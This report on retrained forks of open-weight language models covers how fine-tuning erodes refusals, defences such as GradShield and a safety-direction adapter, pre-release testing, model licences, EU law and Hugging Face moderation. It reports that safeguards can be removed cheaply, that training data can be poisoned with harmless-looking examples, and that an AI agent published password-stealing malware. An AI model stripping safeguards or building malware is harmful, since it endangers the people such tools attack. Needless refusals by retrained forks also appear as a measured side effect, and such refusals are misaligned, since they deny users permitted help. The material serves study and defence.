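Choosing one group's ratings over another's affected only the quality being rated. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no measurable difference to emotional awareness. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to change one value without changing others, although small side effects could have gone undetected.

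It is harder to tell whether any group got a model that suited it better, because GPT-4o mini scored every model and nobody asked the groups to compare the finished models. A lower score for the models trained on conservatives' ratings might only mean that conservatives rate emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o mini.

The experiment doesn't settle whether safeguards remain after retuning, because all seven models were already unrestricted versions when training began. The researchers also never measured refusals. They mostly use "safety" to mean less toxic language, and a polite, sympathetic guide to committing fraud could score well on both of their measures.

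### Protecting safeguards during training

A community can limit how far training moves a model from the original, as an adapter does in Guo and colleagues' experiments. This worked well for 100 examples but poorly for 5,000 with Llama, because many small changes added up.

A developer retuning a model can also mix safety examples into its own data. Hsiung and colleagues trained a 7B model to summarise chats. When safety examples made up 3 per cent of the training data, the model's harmful answer rate was 2.7 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent without them, and its summaries were just as good. Adding safety examples helped less when the model was trained on general instructions, reducing the rate only from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent.

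Filtering takes out the training examples that would do the most damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from a simple definition of an example's harm:

harm of an example = safety of the model trained without it − safety of the model trained with it

Retraining a model once for every example would take far too long, so GradShield estimates the difference each example makes from how it would change the original model. It then removes the examples with the worst scores and trains again. If the first trained model passes its safety test, GradShield skips the filtering, so clean data requires almost no extra computation.

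Hu and colleagues mostly tested GradShield on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 chat summaries and 100 harmful examples. Without protection, the model answered 98 per cent of harmful requests. With it, the model answered 1 per cent and summarised equally well. In a second test, the 100 bad examples contained nothing obviously harmful, and GradShield cut the rate from 75 to 1 per cent. OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for harmful content, only cut the rate to 75 per cent in the first test and 29 per cent in the second.

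Scoring the examples with GradShield takes about as long as one pass of training, which adds 25 per cent to the computing for a typical four-pass run. The second training run requires further computing. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, such as from 97 to 94 per cent on easy science questions. GradShield also worked poorly when 90 per cent of the data were harmful, and the model still answered 25 per cent of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering.

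GradShield suits a company that retrains models for customers, because the company can require the filter, but a community that trains on its own computers can choose not to use it. GradShield's tests also used contaminated data, whereas Guo and colleagues found that random harmless examples can do the damage together, in which case there may be no obvious examples to remove. A filter that protects refusals could also discard the frank answers about medicine or sex that a community most wanted to teach.

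### Restoring safeguards afterwards

Repairing a finished model is attractive when its maker has no record of how it was trained. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* proposes copying selected weights from the original model back into the fork. A short round of safety training is simpler. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it usually had little effect on other abilities, although one repaired model lost more than ten points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

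Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, presented a repair that doesn't require training the fork. They identify the internal pattern that distinguishes the original model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, then use it to make a small change to the weights that strengthens refusal. They store this change in a file that anyone can load into a fork, and the same file works across forks of the same original.

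The first step was to measure what forks had lost, using 15 public tests of harmful answers, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. The eight include deliberately unsafe models and Meta's version from before safety training, so this average doesn't show how much safety forks lose unintentionally. Without Meta's version, the average loss is about 3.1 points. One derivative was 14.2 points less safe than the original, and another was 6.2 points safer.

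Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B were no less safe on average, but they scored 20.1 points worse on needless refusals. Retraining can therefore also make a model refuse questions it used to answer.

| Forks of | Change in safety after the repair | Change in needless refusals | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | 2.1 worse | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | 1.9 worse | +0.7 |
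| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | 4.4 worse | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | 7.6 worse | −2.5 |

On average, the repair restored more safety than the small Llama forks had lost. Their safety score was still 59.3 out of 100, so they gave unsafe responses in about 40 per cent of the safety tests. Three of the eight Llama forks got worse overall, as did the 27B forks on average, because needless refusals outweighed the safety gain. RESTA, an older method, improved safety by less (5.9 points) in the same eight forks but slightly reduced needless refusals.

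These gains are uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. With a single judge, some of the safety gains turned into losses.

No published protection reliably withstands a determined person who has the model's weights, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that theirs does. Their methods are for communities that want to keep a model's safeguards but might otherwise lose them by accident.

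### What a community should test before release

None of these studies justifies releasing a retuned model without testing it. The best-supported approach is to include safety examples in the retraining, as Microsoft did when it removed DeepSeek-R1's political refusals. Retuning a model toward values that discourage harm, such as global citizenship, also looks fairly promising.

Retraining a model on values or ordinary tasks without any safety examples is risky, even if all the material is harmless. The effects can be unpredictable. After retraining, the smaller Basque model gave more unsafe answers, while the larger one gave fewer. A community that only wants a different point of view can avoid this risk by instructing an existing model instead of retraining it.

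None of these experiments tested whether a model with working refusals still refuses the same requests after learning the moral outlook of a real religious or political community, which is the case that matters most for fixed limits.

Before releasing a fork, a community should measure at least the following:

1. **Harmful answers.** Send the same requests to the upstream model and the fork, in every language the fork is meant for. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* requests, the typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a rate of 10 per cent, that is 6 points with 25 requests and 1.5 points with 400, so a small test can easily miss a doubling.
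2. **Needless refusals.** Include harmless questions that sound alarming, especially ones that the community's members really ask.
3. **Role-play and tools.** Test these separately if the fork will play characters or carry out tasks, because a model that refuses in an ordinary chat may not refuse there.
4. **General ability.** A sharp fall suggests that the training was too aggressive and may have damaged refusals as well.
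5. **The values themselves.** Ask members, including those who disagree with the leadership, to compare the fork's answers with the original's without knowing which is which.

The tests should cover the exact file people will use, since compression alone changed what R1 1776 refused. Speakers of the language should also read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge can wrongly label a muddled reply as safe.

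## How licences and legal duties have shaped forks

Software licences have caused several well-known forks and determined which projects could reuse each other's code. Model licences have had less effect so far. People who adapt a model often replace its terms with looser ones, developers have rarely tried to stop them, and some large developers no longer restrict how people use their models. EU law places duties on some people who modify models, but its main test is how much computing they use, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing.

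### Forks caused by a new licence

A company that owns the rights to a program can release the next version on new terms, but people who have the old version can normally keep using it on the old terms. If enough of them dislike the change, they can start a fork from the last version released on the old terms.

A licence change in early 2004 led most of the large Linux distributors to abandon XFree86, the software that drew windows on most Linux desktops. Its developers had added a requirement to credit the project, and the Free Software Foundation considered the new licence incompatible with the GPL. The distributors moved to X.Org, which had started from code that predated the change, and XFree86 published its last version in 2008.

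Three more recent cases began when companies tried to stop competitors from selling services based on their software.

| Program | Licence change | Fork | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | 2021, from Apache 2.0 to a choice of two restrictive licences | OpenSearch, started by Amazon | In 2024, Elasticsearch's owner added a copyleft licence as a third choice, and Amazon handed OpenSearch to the non-profit Linux Foundation |
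| Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | 2023, from a mild copyleft licence to one that bars competing products | OpenTofu, at the Linux Foundation | Terraform kept its new licence, and IBM bought the company behind it |
| Redis, a fast database | 2024, from a permissive licence to a choice of two restrictive ones | Valkey, at the Linux Foundation, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle | In 2025, Redis added a copyleft licence as a third choice |

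All six projects were still releasing new versions in 2025, so none of the originals had died out as XFree86 did. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* compared the three pairs and found that the forks drew contributors from a wider range of organisations than the originals, especially if a neutral foundation ran them. The forks may also have helped persuade two of the three companies to offer an open source licence again.

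But some of the world's richest companies backed OpenSearch and Valkey, and were already making money from the software. A community that forks a model will rarely have backers like that.

### Who can reuse whose code

Copyleft keeps changes available to the upstream project. Apple built its browser engine, WebKit, from KHTML, whose mild copyleft licence required Apple to publish its changes when it distributed the result. KHTML's developers could legally use those changes, but they complained that Apple released them in large batches that were hard to separate. A permissive licence allows closed derivatives, so Sony didn't have to publish its changes when it built the PlayStation 4's operating system from FreeBSD.

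If a fork and its upstream have different licences, it may be possible to copy code in only one direction. LibreOffice can take code from OpenOffice, but OpenOffice can't take LibreOffice's copyleft code and keep its own permissive licence. Redis can likewise use code from Valkey, but Valkey can't copy from newer versions of Redis without giving up its own licence. In 2024, the company behind Terraform accused OpenTofu's developers of copying code it had published under the new terms, but they denied it. Licences are therefore one reason fixes aren't copied between forks, though the maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed talked more about diverging code and lack of time.

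Only 0.6 per cent of models with a listed licence have a copyleft one, according to *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). Copyleft would also achieve less for models than it does for code, because a fork's weights don't reveal the data and settings that the upstream developer would need to repeat an improvement.

### Inside a behavioural-use licence

The best-known behavioural-use licences are OpenRAIL, a family of standard licences that any developer can adopt, and the terms Meta and Google wrote for their open-weight models, Llama and Gemma. They all give broad permission to use, change and share the model, subject to conditions.

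McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, compare how three licences deal with harassment. The licence for BLOOM, a model by the BigScience research project, bans using it "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy bans promoting or facilitating harassment or bullying, and Gemma's bans generating content that does so. A novelist who asks a model for a bully's dialogue clearly isn't harassing anyone, but might still worry about Gemma's rule because it applies to content.

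Some licence bans go far beyond preventing serious harm to outsiders. Gemma's policy forbids pornography, and OpenRAIL licences can forbid using a model to give medical advice, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They think a widespread blanket ban on medical diagnosis may do more harm than good. A clinic that retrained such a model in its patients' language could break the licence without weakening any safeguard. These clauses therefore restrict value retuning as well as misuse.

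The next part requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the licence terms, much as copyleft does. The last part lets the developer withdraw permission after a breach, although copies already downloaded keep working.

| | OpenRAIL | Llama | Gemma, up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | The standard list bans harmful uses, not the removal itself | Banned since Llama 3.2 | The policy bans getting around safety filters |
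| Passing terms on | Any licence for a derivative must include the use restrictions | Recipients get a copy of the agreement, and a derivative's name starts with "Llama" | Recipients get a copy of the agreement, including the use restrictions |
| Commercial limits | None in the open version | The largest companies, with over 700 million monthly users, need Meta's permission | None |
| After a breach | The developer may restrict use of the model | Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model | Google may restrict use or end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model |

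OpenRAIL allows someone to remove a model's refusals to write violent fiction, but Llama 3.2's terms prohibit this, even for a researcher testing how well the safeguards hold.

### A return to permissive licences

In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues listed Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Falcon among the model families with behavioural-use licences, and Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi among those with ordinary open source ones. Two developers in the first group have moved to open source licences. DeepSeek, which had put use restrictions on earlier models, released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta kept its own terms for Llama 4. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

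Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "Modified MIT" licence, but the modifications mean that it is neither MIT nor open source, according to *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a survey by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk.

By number of models, behavioural-use licences were always in the minority. McDuff and colleagues found them on 12.1 per cent of licensed models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5 per cent for open source licences. This is compatible with the finding in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that acceptable-use policies were becoming more common, because that study counted downloads, and a few Llama models accounted for a great many of them.

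The switch to permissive licences simplifies the legal position of every kind of fork. A community that retunes Gemma 4 no longer has to obey Google's rules on sexual content or pass them on. But removing the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't break its licence either, so DeepSeek couldn't use the licence to object even if courts were willing to enforce it.

### How often the terms survive

Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models and found 320,065 parent-child pairs in which both models listed a licence. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of these pairs, about 48,000. Gemma's licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains any of Google's use restrictions, and non-commercial licences were often replaced by ones that allow commercial use.

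To test whether the changes had a direction, the researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that fitted as many changes as possible. This order fits 84 per cent of the changes, whereas even the best order would fit only about half if changes were random. Gemma and Llama licences are mostly near the beginning, and Creative Commons and copyleft licences near the end.

The changes generally move towards looser terms, but the 84 per cent figure is not the share that loosened them. The order places MIT before the stricter GPL, and one version of OpenRAIL near the end despite its use restrictions. Some changes are also legal, since an MIT licence lets people add their own terms, and nobody has counted how many of the 48,000 changes broke a licence.

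Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed models one step further, into applications. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for programs that load them, checking that the code called the model and didn't only mention it in a comment. This gave 362,424 links between a model and an application, and they compared the two licences in each. They found a conflict in 128,568 links, or 35.5 per cent. In 85 per cent of the conflicts, the model had a behavioural-use licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of links from models with behavioural-use licences led to an application with the same type of licence, compared with 25.3 per cent for copyleft models.

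The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they applied two older sets of compatibility rules, designed for ordinary software, they got 3.2 and 1.1 per cent. The older rules don't cover use restrictions, so Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own, but the new rules may be too strict. A program that downloads Llama from Hugging Face at run time doesn't contain Llama. Its author can put an MIT licence on the code and arguably has no duty to pass on Meta's terms, because each user gets the model from Meta's page. The study therefore shows that developers seldom tell users about a model's restrictions, but it probably overstates how many have broken a licence.

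People neglect easy licence terms as well as demanding ones. An MIT or Apache licence requires little more than that anyone who shares the work include the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled with such a licence. The text was missing from 95.8 per cent, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better, with both present in only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the best-known organisations on Hugging Face.

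Applications on GitHub had both in 74.2 per cent of cases, so developers seem to know the rules for code. The difference may arise because GitHub projects usually contain a licence file, while people on Hugging Face pick a licence as a label on the model's page. If the text is missing from a model, people who build on it can't pass the text on. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model without the text, is used in 907 of the applications. Even when a model had everything it should, only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used it kept its copyright notice.

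The 2026 audit warns that people who rely on an incomplete licence may be infringing copyright. The practical danger seems small, because a developer who labelled a model "MIT" would probably find it hard to justify suing someone who trusted the label. The result matters more as evidence about motives. If people forget to copy a licence that is easy to obey, many of those who drop Gemma's restrictions may simply not have read them.

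RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in 2026 and found that almost 70 per cent had no licence, compared with about 62 per cent in McDuff and colleagues' data from a year earlier. Of the models with a licence, more than two thirds used one approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. RedMonk adds that some of these licences must be invalid, because a person who retrains Llama can't grant rights under Apache 2.0 that Meta never gave them.

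None of these studies measures whether people obey the bans. Software companies can scan a program for code they own, but McDuff and colleagues point out that a scan can't show what somebody is doing with a model. They call tools for tracking this "severely lacking", and suggest developing hidden marks in a model's output, ways to identify a model from its behaviour, and public places to report violations. Without such tools, a developer will usually hear of a banned use only if a victim, a journalist or the police discover it.

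### Whether a developer could enforce them

Courts enforce software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeal court held that breaking an open source licence's conditions can infringe copyright. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against Orange, the company behind the Wolof models, for violating the GPL.

Henderson and Lemley, an AI researcher and a law professor, doubt that model licences would fare as well. A licence is a promise not to sue for infringing a right, so it has little force if the right doesn't exist. American copyright protects works by human authors and doesn't protect purely functional things. An automated process produces a model's weights, and they serve only to make the model run, so they probably fail on both counts.

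A contract can bind people even where copyright doesn't apply, but only if they agreed to it. Someone who accepts Meta's terms before downloading Llama may have a contract with Meta, but someone who gets a copy from a friend or another website has not agreed to anything. Stability AI, which makes image generators, ran a public demonstration of one of its own models without linking to any terms. American courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows, so the outcome of a case could depend on where in the country it is heard.

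Henderson and Lemley also think that removing a model's safeguards would not in itself break the law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate that law merely by misusing something they are allowed to access, and a person who downloads a model has access to all of it. The US Copyright Office has similarly concluded that getting around a model's refusals isn't the same as breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work.

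Their analysis covers American law, and courts elsewhere might recognise rights that American courts don't. They accept that a narrow, specific ban could be enforceable against someone who had clearly agreed to it. But as of December 2024 they knew of no developer who had sued over a responsible-use term, even though people had openly used image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of known lawsuits, since companies as large as Meta can afford lawyers.

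The closest thing to a legal test came in March 2023, when Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of the first Llama model. Some recipients disputed the notices, the model kept spreading, and Meta gave up trying to have the copies removed.

Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, take breaches more seriously. They worry that one mislabelled model can pass its legal problems to every model built from it, whose makers may not know its origins. They propose a set of simple licences written for models. They also set out objections to their view, including that weights may not be copyrightable and that nobody has to obey terms they never accepted. Clearer licences could resolve confusion over which terms apply, but they can't make weights copyrightable.

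If Henderson and Lemley are right, anyone might be free to use the weights of the 70 per cent of models without a licence, whereas an unlicensed program is normally off limits because copyright reserves all rights to its author. Llama's weights might also be free to use, as far as copyright is concerned.

### What licences can still do

Even a licence that may not be enforceable can influence people who have something to lose. A large company will often avoid a use that could lead to years of litigation, whatever its chances of winning. Henderson and Lemley also cite research showing that people tend to feel bound by a contract even if a court wouldn't enforce it. One researcher reportedly left Google because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's output, a practice that OpenAI's terms restrict.

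A licence can also give a hosting site a reason to remove a model without a court case. Meta's experience suggests that this works poorly against a model many people want, but it may work against an obscure one with a single uploader. A licence also shows users what the developer considers unacceptable. PEReN, a French government body that advises digital regulators, prefers open models with licences that forbid unethical uses.

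But these effects are strongest on the people least likely to cause trouble. Llama 3.2's terms, for example, forbid removing safeguards and make no exception for good-faith research, so researchers who test safeguards may avoid the model. Henderson and Lemley warn that politicians may rely on such terms instead of effective laws.

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make sure their systems can put a hidden mark in what they generate, and to make keeping this ability a condition of any licence. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the law, so it doesn't depend entirely on copyright. But it will be hard to apply to an anonymous person who altered a downloaded copy and never signed anything.

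### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties regardless of a model's licence. For general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, most of the duties fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk" in the Act), its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

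The Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission expects this if:

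computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into training the original model, the modifier's limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Hardly any fork comes close to using a third as much computing as the original model's training. According to the guidelines, the computing needed is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so when somebody retrains a whole model, the comparison depends only on the data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. To reach a third of that computing in one pass, the Basque team's 4.3 million documents would have had to average more than a million tokens each, longer than most novels. The European Commission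 admits that few modifications may currently meet the test, but says it expects people to use more computing to adapt models in the future.

This spares the language groups and hospitals a lot of paperwork. Even modifiers who cross the threshold mostly have to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, they take on the full set of safety duties and must notify the Commission.

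But the amount of computing is a very poor indicator of whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT with less than a dollar's worth of further training, a trivial change by the one-third test.

The Commission could still argue that removing safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that factors other than computing could make a change significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing. It adds that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.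 Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't say whether a series of small modifications by the same person should be counted together. It is even less clear how to count modifications when several developers train a model in turn, as Meta, DeepSeek and Perplexity did with the smaller version of R1 1776.

The Act has a second gap because it applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. It would cover a company that publishes an altered model to attract customers, but might not cover a hobbyist who uploads one for fun.

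The guidelines may put more pressure on the original developers. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect the risk. This suggests that providers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would have to consider, before release, that someone will remove its safeguards. Such a duty, which the guidelines don't make explicit, would influence forks much more than a rule for the people who make them.

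### Where EU law depends on the licence

Providers of open source models don't have to produce most of the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, the model's licence must let people freely use, change and share it. The guidelines rule out non-commercial licences and licences that require large companies to get extra permission, so Llama's limit of 700 million users would disqualify it. They allow specific restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

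A behavioural-use licence with a short list of dangerous uses could count as open source in the EU, even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it. If the licence also banned pornography or medical advice, it would be harder to show that every restriction was proportionate. The EU's approach is close to the idea of fixed limits, and it gives developers a modest incentive to keep their own preferences out of the list.

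A licence can also shift legal duties from a model's developer to another company. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

### Rules about what people do with a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act as a whole takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

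Other parts of the Act deal with what a finished product does. Certain uses, such as sorting job applications, count as high-risk. Under *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one takes over the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company can also take on these duties if its modification turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. These rules have no computing threshold, so a small firm could become responsible after very little retraining.

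Some laws apply to the harm itself. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, reports that the EU's 2026 amendments expanded the restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. In 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such deepfakes. The city didn't need to show that anyone had agreed to a licence or that anyone owned the weights.

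Henderson and Lemley prefer this kind of law to private terms because elected legislators write it and it applies to everyone. It also leaves communities free to change a model's language, manners or politics. However, authorities can enforce it only against people they can identify, and usually only after those people have hurt someone. A person running an altered model at home is harder to find than a website with paying customers.

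## How norms, names and hosting platforms have shaped forks

Open source developers once discouraged forks by social pressure alone, but the pressure faded after GitHub made copying a project the normal way to contribute to it. Names have been easier to control than code, because a project can own the trademark in its name even if anyone may copy its code. Social pressure and trademarks do little to restrain people who alter AI models. They often have no reputation to lose, and many keep the original model's name. That leaves most decisions about which altered models to allow to the hosting platform Hugging Face, which bans models designed for cyberattacks but has enforced the ban unevenly.

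### The old norm against forking

Open source licences have always allowed forks, but in the 1990s and 2000s most developers treated a fork as a last resort. In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that people forked a project only if they could claim dire necessity, and that they had to justify the fork in public and give it a new name. He thought it odd that developers condemned something every open source licence permitted.

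He explained the norm in terms of reputation. Volunteers work partly for the respect of other programmers, and a fork can take attention and credit from the people who built the original. Because a fork needs contributors, programmers could enforce the norm without a court by refusing to join a fork they thought unjustified. The norm protected small projects from losing half their volunteers in a quarrel. It also spared people from having to pick a side, one of the traditional fears about forks that Zhou and colleagues list.

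In *Producing Open Source Software* (2005), Karl Fogel argued that the right to fork holds projects together even when nobody uses it. A fork hurts everyone involved, so a serious threat of one makes both sides more willing to compromise.

### How the stigma faded

After GitHub launched in 2008, forking became an ordinary step in contributing to a project. By June 2019, more than 114,000 projects on the site had over 50 forks each. Zhou and colleagues' 18 interviews with maintainers of forks and forked projects suggest that this change also largely removed the stigma around hard forks. Many hard forks had begun as contributions that the original developers ignored or refused.

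Eighteen people is a small sample, and those who had forked a project themselves were unlikely to condemn forking. GitHub may not be the only cause. The researchers also point to better tools for managing copies and the growing role of companies, and developers may feel less guilty about forking a company's project than a volunteer's.

Linus Nyman asked 11 programmers about forking for *Hackers on Forking* (2014). All of them saw drawbacks, but they considered the right to fork essential and didn't want anyone to restrict it, whatever a particular fork led to. On this view, a fork can be a bad idea and still be legitimate. That is reasonable for a text editor, since a bad fork mostly inconveniences the people who chose it, but less convincing for an AI model that could help someone attack a hospital.

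### What it would take to contribute to a model

If people fork a project because nobody answers them, its maintainers can prevent some forks by answering. They can also win users back after a fork. Zhou and colleagues recount that when developers forked glibc, a library that many Linux programs depend on, to create libc, glibc's maintainers improved glibc and the fork failed. Nobody seems to have compared responsive projects with unresponsive ones, so it is unclear how many forks better communication would prevent. Maintainers are also sometimes right to refuse a change, because each new feature gives them more to maintain.

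AI companies could try to be responsive too, but they can't copy a separate correction out of retrained weights. The Basque team, for example, would have to send Meta the material behind its version, such as the 4.3 million documents, the tests and the volunteers' ratings. Meta would then have to include it in its next round of training and check that the model hadn't got worse at something else.

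Meta would also need staff to review what people sent and explain any refusals. They could read a code change line by line, but not 4.3 million documents, and a saboteur could hide harmful examples among them. Privacy law would prevent some groups, such as the hospital in Aarau, from sending their data. Others might not want to give a large company texts they had spent years collecting, at least without payment or credit.

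Contributed values may also be unwelcome to other users. Most Basque speakers would welcome better Basque grammar, but people outside a religious community may not want its view of marriage as the model's default. A company could instead add that view as a perspective the model adopts on request.

The easiest contribution to accept would probably be a list of harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses, with good answers written by people who know the subject. A company could check such a list fairly easily. Using it might also reduce demand for unrestricted models, since needless refusals are one reason people want them.

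### Who may use the name

An open source licence usually covers the code but not the project's name. For example, Joyent used its trademark to stop Node.js contributors from calling their fork "node". Trademark rules protect the original project from blame for other people's changes and help users tell the versions apart.

The best-known dispute of this kind involved Firefox and Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain. Debian distributed Firefox with some changes. Mozilla, which owns the Firefox trademark, wanted to approve any changes to a browser with that name and insisted that the name and the official logo be used together. Debian's rules didn't allow the logo because its copyright terms were too restrictive. In 2006, Debian renamed its version Iceweasel, although it was still almost the same program. The two sides settled the dispute in 2016, and Debian went back to the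 name Firefox.

It was harder to say which chain deserved the name Ethereum, because both had the same history until July 2016. The larger chain kept the name, although it had altered the ledger. *Genesis*, a self-described opinionated account on the website of the smaller chain, Ethereum Classic, still contests this. It writes "Ethereum™" for the larger chain, as if its claim to the name were only a legal one, and declares that "Ethereum Classic is Ethereum". It argues that the original project promised applications that nobody could stop, and that only the smaller chain kept that promise.

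The dispute shows that a project's name can be a poor guide to its principles. Someone who wanted an unalterable ledger and chose the chain called Ethereum would have picked the wrong one. But the two names at least let buyers tell the coins apart, and exchanges list them as ETH and ETC.

Mozilla wouldn't let Debian call a modified browser Firefox without approval, whereas Meta requires people who distribute a modified Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Makers of unrestricted models also often keep the original model's name, which makes their versions easy to find and indicates how capable they are. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives examples based on GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek 4.1. Their names combine the original's name and version number with a word such as "unrestricted".

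These titles are fairly informative, since they show both where a model came from and that somebody removed its safeguards. They are less helpful if the maker weakened the safeguards by accident. A Llama derivative that refuses half as often after training on chat summaries could have the same kind of title as one that refuses as often as before, and its maker may not know that the safeguards are weaker.

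Attackers also publish fakes under well-known model names. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes mass counterfeiting of Alibaba's Qwen2 on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes contained no model and worked only for the attacker. In November 2026, an AI agent published a program for stealing passwords and keys that looked like a retrained Llama 3.2, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

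Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies since 2022. OODA Loop reports that a scan of the site nevertheless found fake accounts posing as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, and that a model falsely attributed to the genetics company 23andMe had thousands of downloads. Verification helps users who check which account a model came from, but anyone can still use "Llama" in a model's title.

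### What Hugging Face forbids

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). A Hugging Face rule can affect more forks than almost any single developer's licence, and the company can enforce it without going to court.

*Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces Hugging Face's clause on cyberattacks. The clause bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content or suspend the account. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

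The word "designed" makes the first ban depend on a model's purpose. As Stokel-Walker points out, somebody can remove safeguards from a model without intending the model for cyberattacks. The second ban is harder to interpret, because many ordinary models can write malicious code if someone gets past their refusals. A ban on every model that can do so would cover much of the site.

A stricter clause in the policy requires people to take steps, before uploading a model, to minimise the risk that anyone could use it to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. The clause concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, and a model that refuses nothing would be hard to reconcile with it. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty for Australian users, so it may not apply to most uploaders.

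Hugging Face has generally preferred persuasion to removal. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value, especially over how models represent real people. The company wanted users and uploaders to resolve conflicts together, and planned to step in only when necessary. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, where complaints can be ethical as well as legal. Like the old norm against forking, this exposes uploaders to other people's disapproval. It probably works best on people with a reputation to protect, but 10a Labs found that most accounts publishing models without safeguards had published only one.

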